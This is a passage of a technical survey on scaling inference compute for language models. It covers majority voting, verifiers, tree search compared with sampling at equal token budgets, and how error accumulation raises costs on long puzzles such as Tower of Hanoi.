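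Wrong answers are often scattered, which makes the condition easier to meet because the right answer then only has to be more common than any single wrong one. If 30% of the samples are right and the rest are split evenly among seven wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 10% and the vote converges on the right one. If 40% of the samples instead share one mistake, the vote converges on that mistake.

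How quickly voting settles on the most common answer depends on the margin γ, the gap between the shares of that answer and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that N independent votes over A possible answers return the most common one with probability at least 1 − (A − 1) × e^(−Nγ²/2). In the example, A = 8 and γ = 0.2, so 248 votes guarantee a probability of at least 95%. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of votes needed. The bound is very conservative, though. For 11 votes between two answers at p = 0.6, it gives only 20%, while the true probability is 75%.

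Scattering makes a large difference in practice. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analyzed 256 samples for each of 500 MATH problems from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Only 20% of the problems had p above one half, but the vote was right on 45%, compared with about 27% for a single sample. The vote's accuracy levelled off by about 64 samples, while coverage kept rising to 88%. On 43% of the problems, the model wrote the right answer at least once but the vote returned a different one.

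### When extra votes lower accuracy

Wang and colleagues tested the harmful case by increasing the number of samples on question-answering problems where the right answer was not the majority answer. Accuracy on these problems fell. Because they chose the problems for having the wrong majority, some fall was almost certain, so the test confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often it matters. On their full datasets, accuracy under voting rose smoothly with more samples. *Best-of-∞* (2025) also reports that voting improves with more samples, with a few exceptions.

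Accuracy on a whole benchmark can still rise at first and then fall, as in the last row of the table. The first few votes help because they quickly settle the easy problems, but with more votes, the majority on hard problems slowly shifts towards the wrong answer. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues with showing in 2024 that mixed difficulty can cause such a reversal. It extends the theory to any mixture of difficulties, including some for which accuracy changes direction infinitely many times as votes are added. Testing only three and 101 votes could therefore miss the best number.

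### Picking the right answer

A system's accuracy matches its coverage only if it picks a correct answer whenever it has sampled one. Brown and colleagues measured the gap for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, choosing answers by majority voting, by best-of-N with a learned verifier, and by a vote weighted by that verifier's scores. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest accuracy gain from any of the three methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

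Right answers are rare on the problems where extra samples could help. Suppose 1% of the samples are right, and a verifier passes every right answer but also one wrong answer in 100. Out of 10,000 samples, it passes 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones. A system that returns one of these at random is right about half the time, and drawing more samples doesn't change that proportion. Accuracy would rise to about 91% if the verifier passed only one wrong answer in 1,000.

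Language models have been far worse judges than that. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether answers to GSM8K problems were correct, and it accepted 99% of the right answers but also 84% of the wrong ones.

A formal proof checker is close to an ideal verifier. When a model writes a proof in the formal language Lean, a computer checks every step and rejects invalid proofs, so coverage becomes accuracy with little extra compute. Code can also check Game of 24 answers exactly. In Wang and colleagues' run, at least one of 100 GPT-4 chains was correct for 56% of the puzzles, but the top-voted answer was correct for only 17%. Checking the answers with code recovers the 39-point difference.

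Software tests are less reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same fix. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. The 56% score on SWE-bench Lite also relied on each project's test suite to decide which fixes were correct. To get the same result, a developer would need tests of that quality before the bug was fixed, and these are not always available.

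Word problems have no such check, but the samples do contain correct reasoning for a better verifier to find. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had reached the right answer on GSM8K, and the reasoning was correct in more than 90%. Few were lucky guesses, even on problems the model rarely solved.

The gap between coverage and selected accuracy depends on the model and the task. On GSM8K, Bay and Yearick found that two Llama 3 models reached about 100% coverage after 10,000 samples, but voting accuracy was 87% for the smaller model and 97% for the larger. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) compared small Qwen models on five benchmarks, and coverage exceeded voting accuracy in every case, by a median of 4.2 points.

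Taking more samples sometimes adds almost nothing to accuracy. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. It collected 594 sets of five answers, and in 87.5% of the sets all five were the same letter. The first answer was right in 283 sets, and perfect selection among the five would have added only 18 more. When a language model chose among the five, it gained 5 of those 18 but replaced a right first answer with a wrong one 15 times. Majority voting also got ten fewer sets right than the first answer alone, so both methods used more compute and gave slightly worse results.

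### Cost per extra point

Zhao and Ren give a simple formula for the cost of sampling:

total cost = N × (cost of a proposal + cost of verifying it) + overhead

The overhead covers coordination, such as running the vote. If each proposal costs 2.1 cents, as the reasoning model's answer to the apple problem did, and p = 0.01, the 299 samples needed for 95% coverage cost $6.28. If a second model checks each sample by reading the 500 tokens of question and solution and writing 400 tokens, each check costs 2.5 cents and the total rises to $13.75. A short program that checks answers exactly costs almost nothing to run and is more accurate.

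It also lets the system draw one sample at a time, up to 299, and stop at the first correct one. This takes 95 samples on average, which cost about $2, but the wait is longer because the samples no longer run in parallel.

Zhao and Ren recommend adding samples only while the gain in selected accuracy justifies the extra compute. When to stop therefore depends heavily on the judge. In Brown and colleagues' MATH test, going from 100 to 10,000 samples took about 100 times as much compute. That increase would have raised accuracy by 15.5 points with a perfect judge, compared with 0.9 points with the methods they had.

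## Does tree search beat plain sampling at the same budget?

When both methods use the same number of tokens, sampling independent answers and choosing among them tends to match or beat tree search, and it takes less time. Tree search wins in some settings, mostly where the system gets reliable feedback on partial solutions.

### What unmatched comparisons hide

Papers that introduce a search method often compare it with a single chain of thought. If the search uses 50 times as many tokens, plain sampling might achieve some of the same gain with that many tokens. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that MCTS methods routinely gain 10% to 40% over greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable token at every step and answers once. Greedy decoding uses about the least compute of any baseline, so those gains combine the benefit of searching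 with the benefit of using more compute.

A comparison at equal numbers of calls can still be unfair, because one call can produce several answers. In their study of token budgets, Wang and colleagues built a strategy that asks for four answers in each call. At 15 calls it seemed to beat self-consistency, but it had up to 60 answers while self-consistency had 15. At equal numbers of tokens, it never beat self-consistency.

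Token counts can mislead as well, because a second model often does the judging. Wei, Zhang and colleagues want papers to report four quantities separately: the compute for generating text, the compute for scoring it, the cost of outside checks such as running tests, and the time that passes. They approximate the total for one question as

C ≈ 2 × P₁ × T₁ + 2 × P₂ × T₂ + V

where P₁ and P₂ are the parameter counts of the generating model and the verifier, T₁ and T₂ are the tokens each one processes, and V is the cost of outside checks. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters writes 10,000 tokens, which takes about 160 trillion operations. If a verifier with 7 billion parameters processes 20,000 tokens while scoring the steps, it adds 280 trillion. A comparison that counted only the first model's output would miss nearly two thirds of the arithmetic.

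### Self-consistency against more elaborate methods

Wang and colleagues gave each method at most 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. They took 100 questions from each of five datasets, covering mathematics, common sense and questions that require several facts. Self-consistency used the budget for 20 independent chains.

Self-consistency regularly beat multi-agent debate and Reflexion, except on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several documents, where the three did about equally well. In multi-agent debate, six copies of a model answer the question, then read each other's answers and revise over two more rounds, for 18 calls in all. In Reflexion, a model makes up to ten attempts and writes a reflection on what went wrong after each failure, for up to 19 calls. Self-consistency also beat most of the prompting methods that plan first or split the question into parts,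 even when those methods voted over several samples too. The exception was again HotpotQA, where planning first and then voting did better.

The first round of the debate is identical to self-consistency with six chains, so the two methods score the same up to the sixth call. After that, the debate's gains shrink and it takes more compute, because every agent reads what the others wrote. The answers also become less varied with each round, which Wang and colleagues suspect makes the group more likely to settle on a shared mistake. Tree search can lose variety in a similar way. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* points out that next steps that a model lists in a single call often differ less in meaning than independent samples do.

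Reflexion beat self-consistency by a large margin when an oracle identified the correct answers. When GPT-4 judged the attempts instead, the advantage disappeared.

### Tree of Thoughts with a stronger and a weaker model

ToT did better than the other elaborate methods, at least on the Game of 24. The table shows results from Wang and colleagues on the same 100 puzzles that Yao and colleagues used. In the last column, a puzzle counts as solved if any of the method's outputs is right. This measure suits a user who can check answers with a program.

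| Method | Returned answer is right | Any output is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 100 chains | 17% | 56% |
| GPT-4, ToT, beam width 1 | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-4, ToT, beam width 3 | 77% | 77% |
| GPT-4, ToT, beam width 5 | 74% | 76% |
| Same, one rating per state instead of three | 73% | 75% |
| Same, GPT-3.5 rates the states | 68% | 72% |
| GPT-4, ToT, random ratings | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5, 100 chains | 4% | 46% |
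| GPT-3.5, ToT, beam width 5 | 25% | 35% |

With GPT-4, ToT scores higher in both columns. Wang and colleagues found that the other strategies level off early on this puzzle, so a larger budget would not close the gap. With GPT-3.5, ToT solves 35% of the puzzles against 46% for the 100 chains, and the paper concludes that simpler strategies are better for weaker models. That conclusion depends on being able to pick the right answer out of the 100, which code can do for this puzzle. If only the returned answer counts, ToT leads 25% to 4%.

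Random ratings make the search almost useless, so its advantage depends on the model's ability to tell good states from bad ones. The ratings don't have to come from an expensive model, though. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the rater raised the cost of the 100 puzzles from $33.53 to $159.87, but the success rate only from 72% to 76%. Each of the four extra solved puzzles cost about $32, compared with an average of $0.47 per solved puzzle with GPT-3.5 as the rater.

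Much of the remaining compute also seems to have added little accuracy. By the formula given earlier for counting ToT's calls, with eight proposals per state, rating each candidate once instead of three times cuts the search from 275 calls to 99. This solved one fewer puzzle out of 100. A beam width of three needs 175 calls and solved as many puzzles as a width of five, or slightly more. Differences this small could be chance, but the default settings clearly used the budget inefficiently.

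### How accurate the verifier has to be

Tree search depends on its verifier at every step. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate the verifier needs to be. They used CodeLlama, an open model for writing code with 13 billion parameters, to write database queries for two sets of questions, Spider and Bird, and short Python programs for GSM8K. They compared three methods:

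- Re-ranking, which is best-of-N with five samples.
- Iterative correction, which revises the best program so far for up to ten rounds.
- Tree search, a form of MCTS that adds one line or clause at a time. The model completes each partial program several times, and the best completion sets the score.

The researchers first simulated a verifier so they could control its accuracy. It compared each program's result with the known answer, then returned the true score with a set probability and the opposite score otherwise. When the verifier was at most 80% accurate, tree search did worse than both other methods on every dataset. At 90% accuracy, tree search improved sharply and began to lead. With a perfect verifier, the scores were as follows.

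| Questions | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |
| Bird | 27.0% | 32.7% | 29.3% |
| GSM8K | 64.1% | 66.0% | 73.0% |

Tree search's lead over re-ranking was statistically significant only on Spider. Tree search was too slow to run on all 500 GSM8K problems, so its GSM8K figure comes from 100 of them.

Chen and colleagues then tested real verifiers by showing them pairs of programs, one right and one wrong, and counting how often the right one scored higher. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was about 76% on the two database sets and 94% on GSM8K, while GPT-3.5's was between 64% and 72%. They also examined 50 pairs that CodeLlama had misjudged, and in half of them the query it scored higher would not run. When they gave GPT-3.5 the result of running each query, its accuracy rose to about 90% on both database sets.

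Even this was not enough for tree search to clearly beat re-ranking. With the improved GPT-3.5 as the verifier, tree search scored 66.0% on Spider against 67.0% for re-ranking, and 22.7% on Bird against 22.3%. With a version of CodeLlama trained for judging, it scored lower than re-ranking on both. Search therefore starts to become worthwhile at a verifier accuracy of roughly 90%, but that accuracy does not guarantee a gain.

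These comparisons also favor tree search because they did not limit its time. On Bird, re-ranking took 16 to 24 seconds per question, while tree search took 263 to 405 seconds, about 15 to 23 times as long. Re-ranking could have drawn many more samples in that time, though the extra samples might not have helped much with a weak verifier.

On Spider, tree search failed on 28 questions that re-ranking answered correctly. In 17 of them, the verifier scored a wrong program above a right one, and in the other 11, the search stopped before it found a right program. When a wrong partial program gets a high score, the search keeps building on it and hardly explores anything else.

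### Step scores in mathematics

In mathematics, a process reward model usually guides the search. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared several searches with best-of-8 on 23 sets of problems, from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad questions. They used one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the process reward model its developers released with it.

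| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.9% | 210 million |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 million |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 million |

Neither beam search nor MCTS was more accurate than best-of-8, though beam search used about two and a half times as many tokens and MCTS used 11 times as many. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, reached a final answer on only 53% of the problems. At least one of the eight samples was correct on 79.8% of the problems, so a better way of choosing among them could have gained up to seven points over best-of-8.

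The MCTS average includes a strange result on MMLU STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, where MCTS scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. This may reflect a fault in that run more than a weakness of the method. Without this set, the two methods are still about tied, with MCTS averaging 73.0% and best-of-8 averaging 72.6%, but MCTS uses 11 times as many tokens.

Search showed the most promise on the hardest problems. On 60 questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American math competition for strong high-school students, MCTS solved 15 and best-of-8 solved 9. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result suggests that an average over mostly easy problem sets could hide a benefit on difficult ones.

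Cinquin and colleagues trace the poor results to the step scores. The correlation between a step's score and whether the final answer was right was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps before the end. Best-of-N can ignore the early scores and use only the last one, but a search has to use them to choose which steps to pursue. Scoring errors also compound. If a search has to choose a sound step ten times in a row and its verifier picks one 95% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

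Two more results support this explanation. When a greedy search chose from 20 possible next steps instead of 6, it generated more than three times as many tokens, but its accuracy went from 71.6% to 71.2%. A search that keeps sampling next steps until another sample no longer seems worth the compute did no better than majority voting. Finding steps with higher scores does not help when the scores are too weak a guide to which steps are right. The scores were also less reliable on problem sets that the process reward model had not been trained on. The study tested only one pair of models, so a better process reward model might change the result.

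### Changing the search as the budget runs out

Part of the problem may be how a search uses its token budget. Ordinary MCTS uses the budget only to decide when to stop, so it may open new branches when too few tokens remain to finish them. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, propose Budget-Guided MCTS, which explores widely at first and then concentrates on finishing its best candidates.

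In the version of MCTS they start from, the search moves down the tree by repeatedly choosing the branch with the highest value of

W/m + c × P × √(ln M / m)

Here W/m is the average verifier score of the m states in the branch, M is the number of states under its parent, P is a weight based on the scores of the competing branches, and c is a constant. The first term favors branches that have scored well, and the second favors branches the search has explored little.

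Budget-Guided MCTS tracks ρ, the fraction of the token budget that remains, and uses it in three ways. It multiplies the exploration term by ρ, so the preference for unexplored branches shrinks to zero as the budget runs out. It adds a bonus to every unfinished state, equal to (1 − ρ) times the state's depth divided by the depth at which answers usually appear. This bonus starts at zero and grows as tokens are used. It also scores the option of opening a new branch as μ + ρσ², where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the existing branches' scores. New branches are therefore favoured most early in the search, when the existing scores vary widely.

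Suppose a parent has ten states under it, including itself. Branch A has eight states, an average score of 0.80 and a weight of 0.55. Branch B has one state, a score of 0.60 and a weight of 0.45. Answers usually appear at depth 8, and the states in A have an average depth of 4, while the state in B has a depth of 2. With c = √2, the values are:

| Budget remaining | Branch A | Branch B | The search picks |
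|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.22 | 1.57 | B |
| 10% | 1.29 | 0.92 | A |

At first, the search selects B because it has barely explored that branch. It switches to A after using about 44% of the budget. Ordinary MCTS would keep selecting B until it had added more states to that branch.

Miyamoto and colleagues tested the methods on the hardest problems from a 500-problem sample of MATH and on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 output tokens per problem. For repeated sampling, they used best-of-N with a process reward model as the verifier. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three budgets.

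| Model | Problems | Repeated sampling | Ordinary MCTS | Budget-Guided MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 42.7% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME | 4.8% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 66.6% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME | 16.7% | 16.3% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | MATH | 76.5% | 75.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Ordinary MCTS scores below repeated sampling in five of the six rows. The exception is Llama on AIME, where it leads by about one problem out of 60. Budget-Guided MCTS leads in every row, by between 0.7 and 3.9 percentage points. Its lead is smallest with Llama on MATH, where repeated sampling was slightly ahead at 30,000 tokens, 45.0% against 44.3%. Two other published tree searches did much worse than sampling on that test. One of them stops early to save tokens, which is a disadvantage under a fixed budget, where unspent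 tokens have no value.

The comparison also omits some of the compute, because its budget counts only the output tokens of the model that writes the solutions. It excludes input tokens and the work of the process reward model, which scores every new step in a tree search but only complete answers in repeated sampling. Miyamoto and colleagues list both omissions as future work. Counting all the compute would shift the comparison toward sampling and could erase some of tree search's smaller leads.

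It is also unclear how much each of the three changes contributes. Removing the bonus for depth raised Llama's average accuracy on MATH from 43.4% to 44.8% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 69.1% to 68.0%. Each of these figures comes from only two or three runs, so they are better evidence about the general approach than about any one formula.

### A tree search that turned out to be sampling

Methods that use the same number of tokens can still differ in other ways, such as the prompt. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a case where the prompt explained the whole advantage of a tree search. They used a benchmark where a model plans a disaster response by combining 26 software tools, for example to map a flood and then assess the damage to buildings. A plan counts as correct only if it matches an expert-validated plan.

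The researchers took an existing MCTS program that can make five kinds of move, such as rephrasing the question or refining an earlier answer, and turned off all but one. The remaining move writes a complete plan as a chain of thought. The program still builds what it calls a tree, but no plan depends on any earlier plan, so it is really independent sampling with a different prompt. To confirm this, they ran ordinary sampling with the tree's prompt. The results for GPT-4o-mini on 183 tasks were:

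| Method | Found a correct plan | Returned a correct plan | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 139 | 121 | 238,000 |
| Tree search with one kind of move | 153 | 131 | 242,000 |
| Independent sampling with the tree's prompt | 154 | 129 | 242,000 |
| Tree search with all five moves | 146 | 123 | 239,000 |

The third row shows that the prompt accounts for all 14 of the extra correct plans the tree found compared with sampling at almost the same budget. The search with all five moves, in which later steps can build on earlier ones, did not differ significantly from ordinary sampling on this model. On a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, it found significantly fewer correct plans. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested only one benchmark and two models, so they do not conclude that adaptive tree search is ineffective in general.

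Their method, which they call the Discovery-Validation-Selection decomposition, splits the loss of correct plans into stages. If O is the number of tasks for which the system found a correct plan and S is the number for which it returned one, then

O − S = F + V + E

where F counts the tasks in which a check of the plan's format removed the last correct plan, V counts those in which a wrong plan got more votes, and E counts those in which a correct plan tied for first place and lost the tie-break. Across 11 sets of candidate plans, the gap between O and S was between 18 and 34 tasks. The format check never removed the last correct plan. Of the 289 losses, 265 were lost votes and 24 were lost ties.

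The methods differed by less than this, with the number of correct plans returned varying by at most 11 tasks within any one model and run. A better way to choose among the candidates would therefore have helped more than any of the searches did. But choosing well is difficult. A verifier that could read the tool specifications and choose from the three plans with the most votes corrected 90 of the majority's mistakes but overturned 175 correct decisions.

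Chen, Zhang and colleagues also describe two mistakes that can affect a matched comparison. In an earlier version of their experiment, every sampling request used the same random seed, a number that fixes the random choices a model makes. This roughly halved the number of different responses and so weakened the baseline. In another case, they merged candidates from two runs but counted only the tokens used for the candidates they kept, which gave 232,000 tokens per task instead of the true 414,000.

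### Where search wins

Search can do much better when something outside the model measures the results. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) used GPT-5 to improve the code that trains a small language model called nanoGPT. In each round, GPT-5 proposed 80 ideas, and the system ran them to see how well the trained model performed. The next round could draw on those results. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-5 produce 80, 160 and 240 ideas independently and kept the best.

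Tree search and plain sampling did about equally well after the first 80 ideas, because the search had no earlier results to learn from yet. From the second round on, the search was significantly better at the same number of ideas. The comparison covers only three rounds of one task and matches the number of ideas, not tokens. The search also has to read the earlier results, although the training runs probably used far more compute than this extra input. In the Stanford dissertation *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) argues that this kind of search lets AI explore more ways of configuring a learning algorithm than human researchers could try by hand.

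This search had two advantages that most of the others in this section lacked. Its feedback was measured rather than judged by a model, and each round could use the results of earlier rounds. In multi-agent debate, agents can read earlier answers but have no measurement of which are right, so they tend to converge whether or not the shared answer is correct. Sampling with an exact checker does measure correctness, but it doesn't use earlier results, so the hundredth sample is no more likely to be right than the first. It still works well when a model can produce a full solution by chance.

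An experiment by Miyamoto and colleagues on 120 university-level physics problems shows how much the feedback matters. No suitable process reward model existed for physics, so they scored each partial solution by having the model finish it five times and counting how many answers matched the official one. Ordinary MCTS, which had mostly trailed sampling in mathematics, now clearly beat it, by 23.7% to 14.7% with Qwen2.5-7B and by 32.6% to 24.0% with Qwen3-32B. This method can't be used on new problems because it requires knowing the answer in advance, but the result suggests that the verifier, not the search, limited MCTS in the mathematics tests.

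In their survey, Wei, Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend tree search for tasks with a dependable final check, such as programs with unit tests or mathematics with numeric answers. They advise against it when the verifier's scores correlate poorly with correctness, when the questions are easy, or when checking uses most of the budget. They also report that using roughly 20% to 30% of the compute for evaluation works well across studies. ToT on the Game of 24 was far above this range, at least by number of calls, since about 96% of its calls were ratings.

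Developers can test whether their verifier is good enough before running a search. They can collect pairs of right and wrong solutions to problems with known answers, as Chen, White and colleagues did, and count how often the verifier ranks the right one higher. If the result is well below 90%, the same budget is probably better spent on independent samples.

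## How does the cost grow as problems get harder?

Harder problems usually take more steps, and one wrong step can make the final answer wrong. Small error rates therefore compound, and the compute needed to get a correct answer can grow exponentially with the number of steps. How fast it grows depends on how reliable each step is and whether anything checks the steps along the way.

### A model of a chain of steps

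Suppose a solution has d steps and a model gets each one right with probability q. The whole chain is then right with probability q^d, and the model needs 1/q^d attempts on average to produce one correct chain. A perfect step checker changes the arithmetic. The model redraws a wrong step until it gets that step right, which takes 1/q tries, so the full solution takes about d/q steps. For q = 0.95:

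| Steps in the solution | Chance that a chain is right | Attempts needed | Steps written without a checker | Steps written with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 1.7 | 17 | 11 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 13 | 650 | 53 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 169 | 16,900 | 105 |
| 200 | 0.0035% | 28,500 | 5.7 million | 211 |

Doubling the length squares the number of attempts, but it only doubles the work when a perfect checker is available.

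Real checkers sometimes reject right steps and accept wrong ones. If a checker rejects the right step 2% of the time, and the search never returns to a rejected step, the right path survives 100 steps with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. The search would then need about 7.5 tries on average, which is still far less compute than working without a checker. But repeating the search doesn't help if the checker rejects the same right step every time. A checker that accepts every right step but also accepts one wrong step in ten leaves a 59% chance of a correct chain at 100 steps.

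Loosening the checker makes it less likely to reject the right path, but it also leaves more branches to search. Madahar points out that if a model proposes k next steps and the search keeps a fraction a of them, about (ak)^d branches survive after d steps. With eight proposals and a quarter of them kept, the number of branches doubles at every step and passes a million after 20. Tree of Thoughts avoids this growth by using a fixed beam width, but it may drop the right branch.

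### Where real problems break the model

This estimate assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent, that the language model never repairs a mistake, and that something can recognise a correct answer at the end. If the language model fixed half of its errors as it went, the per-step success rate q would rise from 0.95 to 0.975, and a 100-step problem would need 13 attempts instead of 169.

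An experiment in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) tests the other assumptions by training copies of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to fill in Sudoku grids without writing any reasoning. Each copy worked on grids with a fixed number of randomly placed blanks, and the researchers drew 32 samples for each of 256 test puzzles. The last column is the per-cell success rate that would produce the one-sample result.

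| Blank cells | One sample right | At least one of 32 right | Implied success per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.1% | 91.8% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 78.6% | 89.8% | 0.97 |
| 16 | 55.9% | 71.9% | 0.96 |
| 32 | 8.7% | 16.4% | 0.93 |

Up to 16 blanks, the success rate per cell is nearly constant, as the 1/q^d model assumes. It drops at 32 blanks, probably because fewer given digits make each cell harder to work out. Retries also help much less than the model predicts. If every 32-blank puzzle had an 8.7% chance of being solved per sample, 32 samples would solve 95% of them, but they solved 16%. As with the benchmarks discussed earlier, the puzzles differ in difficulty, so the model underestimates how many samples the hard ones need.

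Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested whether errors are independent. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 about 200,000 prompts on eight kinds of repetitive task, such as reversing a list or multiplying long numbers. The formula for accuracy under independent errors, (1 − r)^length, fitted the results poorly. They propose that small errors in the network's attention, the mechanism that picks out relevant earlier tokens, add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. In their formula, accuracy stays near 100% for short tasks and then falls as a power of the length, which is slower than exponential decay.

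If errors can occur in two "directions", the formula gives an accuracy of 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)), where c is the length of the task and r is a noise rate. If r is set to give 7.7% accuracy at 50 steps, as in the table above, accuracy falls to 2.0% at 100 steps and 0.5% at 200. The expected number of attempts at 200 steps would then be about 200 instead of 28,500, but only if every problem of that length were equally hard. The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all until the prompt forced the model to use one particular algorithm, which suggests that Pro otherwise switches methods as the numbers get longer.

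### Puzzles of adjustable size

Ordinary benchmarks mix easy and hard problems from different fields, so they are poor tools for measuring how difficulty affects cost. Puzzles are better because a researcher can make them larger without changing the rules. The best-known experiment of this kind comes from Apple, where Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles:

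- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: swap the positions of n red and n blue checkers on a line, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is present.
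- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers ran reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 25 times at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer for the DeepSeek and Claude models. A simulator checked every move. Standard models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, reasoning models led at medium sizes, and both scored close to zero beyond a certain size. Token use rose with puzzle size at first, then fell near the point where accuracy collapsed, although the models were usually well below their token limits. An attempt at a very large puzzle could therefore use fewer tokens than an attempt at a medium one, but the tokens used per solved puzzle grew without limit as accuracy approached zero.

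Even when given the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a limit on the models' ability to carry out logical steps. They also found it odd that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in the 10-disk Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in River Crossing.

The step-success model can produce a similar collapse without any change in how the model reasons. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate per move gives a steep drop:

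| Disks | Moves | Solved if each move is 99% reliable | Solved if each move is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% |

The 99% column resembles the Apple results, in which the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Cutting the error rate per move tenfold lets a model solve puzzles with only about three more disks. Raju and Netrapalli give direct evidence for this explanation. They supplied an explicit algorithm for the 10-disk puzzle, shuffled the disk labels so that a memorised solution would not help, and asked for only the first c moves. Accuracy still fell sharply as c grew, and their formula for accumulating errors fitted the decline.

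A constant error rate does not explain everything. If the rate were constant, the first mistake should come at about the same place in any long puzzle, but Shojaee and colleagues found it at around move 40 with eight disks, near move 100 with ten, and before move 50 with twelve.

### The dispute over output limits and unsolvable puzzles

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) argued that the experiment's design caused the collapse. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. Some models also stopped early and wrote that they wanted to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

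Output limits cannot explain the failures at eight disks, where the solution takes about 2,550 tokens. In a revised reply, Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models stopped on their own. But stopping early does not explain wrong moves early in the answer. Writing a program also tests a different ability, since it requires knowing the algorithm but not carrying out hundreds of moves without error.

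Two later experiments support Apple on this point. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models a limit of 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi. No answer reached it, so the paper concluded that tokens were not the main constraint. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, then continued from the resulting position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks.

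Lawsen correctly pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the original test marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues later restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs and replied that the accuracy of most of their models had already collapsed at three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves.

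When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river-crossing puzzles, it reliably solved ones with as many as 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. A puzzle that size takes nearly 200 crossings, but the solution repeats a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. Gemini used the most tokens and solved the fewest puzzles when there were four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where few sequences of moves work. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty by itself, because the chance of getting each step right varies so much between puzzles.

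### A million steps without an error

If accumulated errors cause the collapse, checking each step should prevent it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each model call covered one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position.

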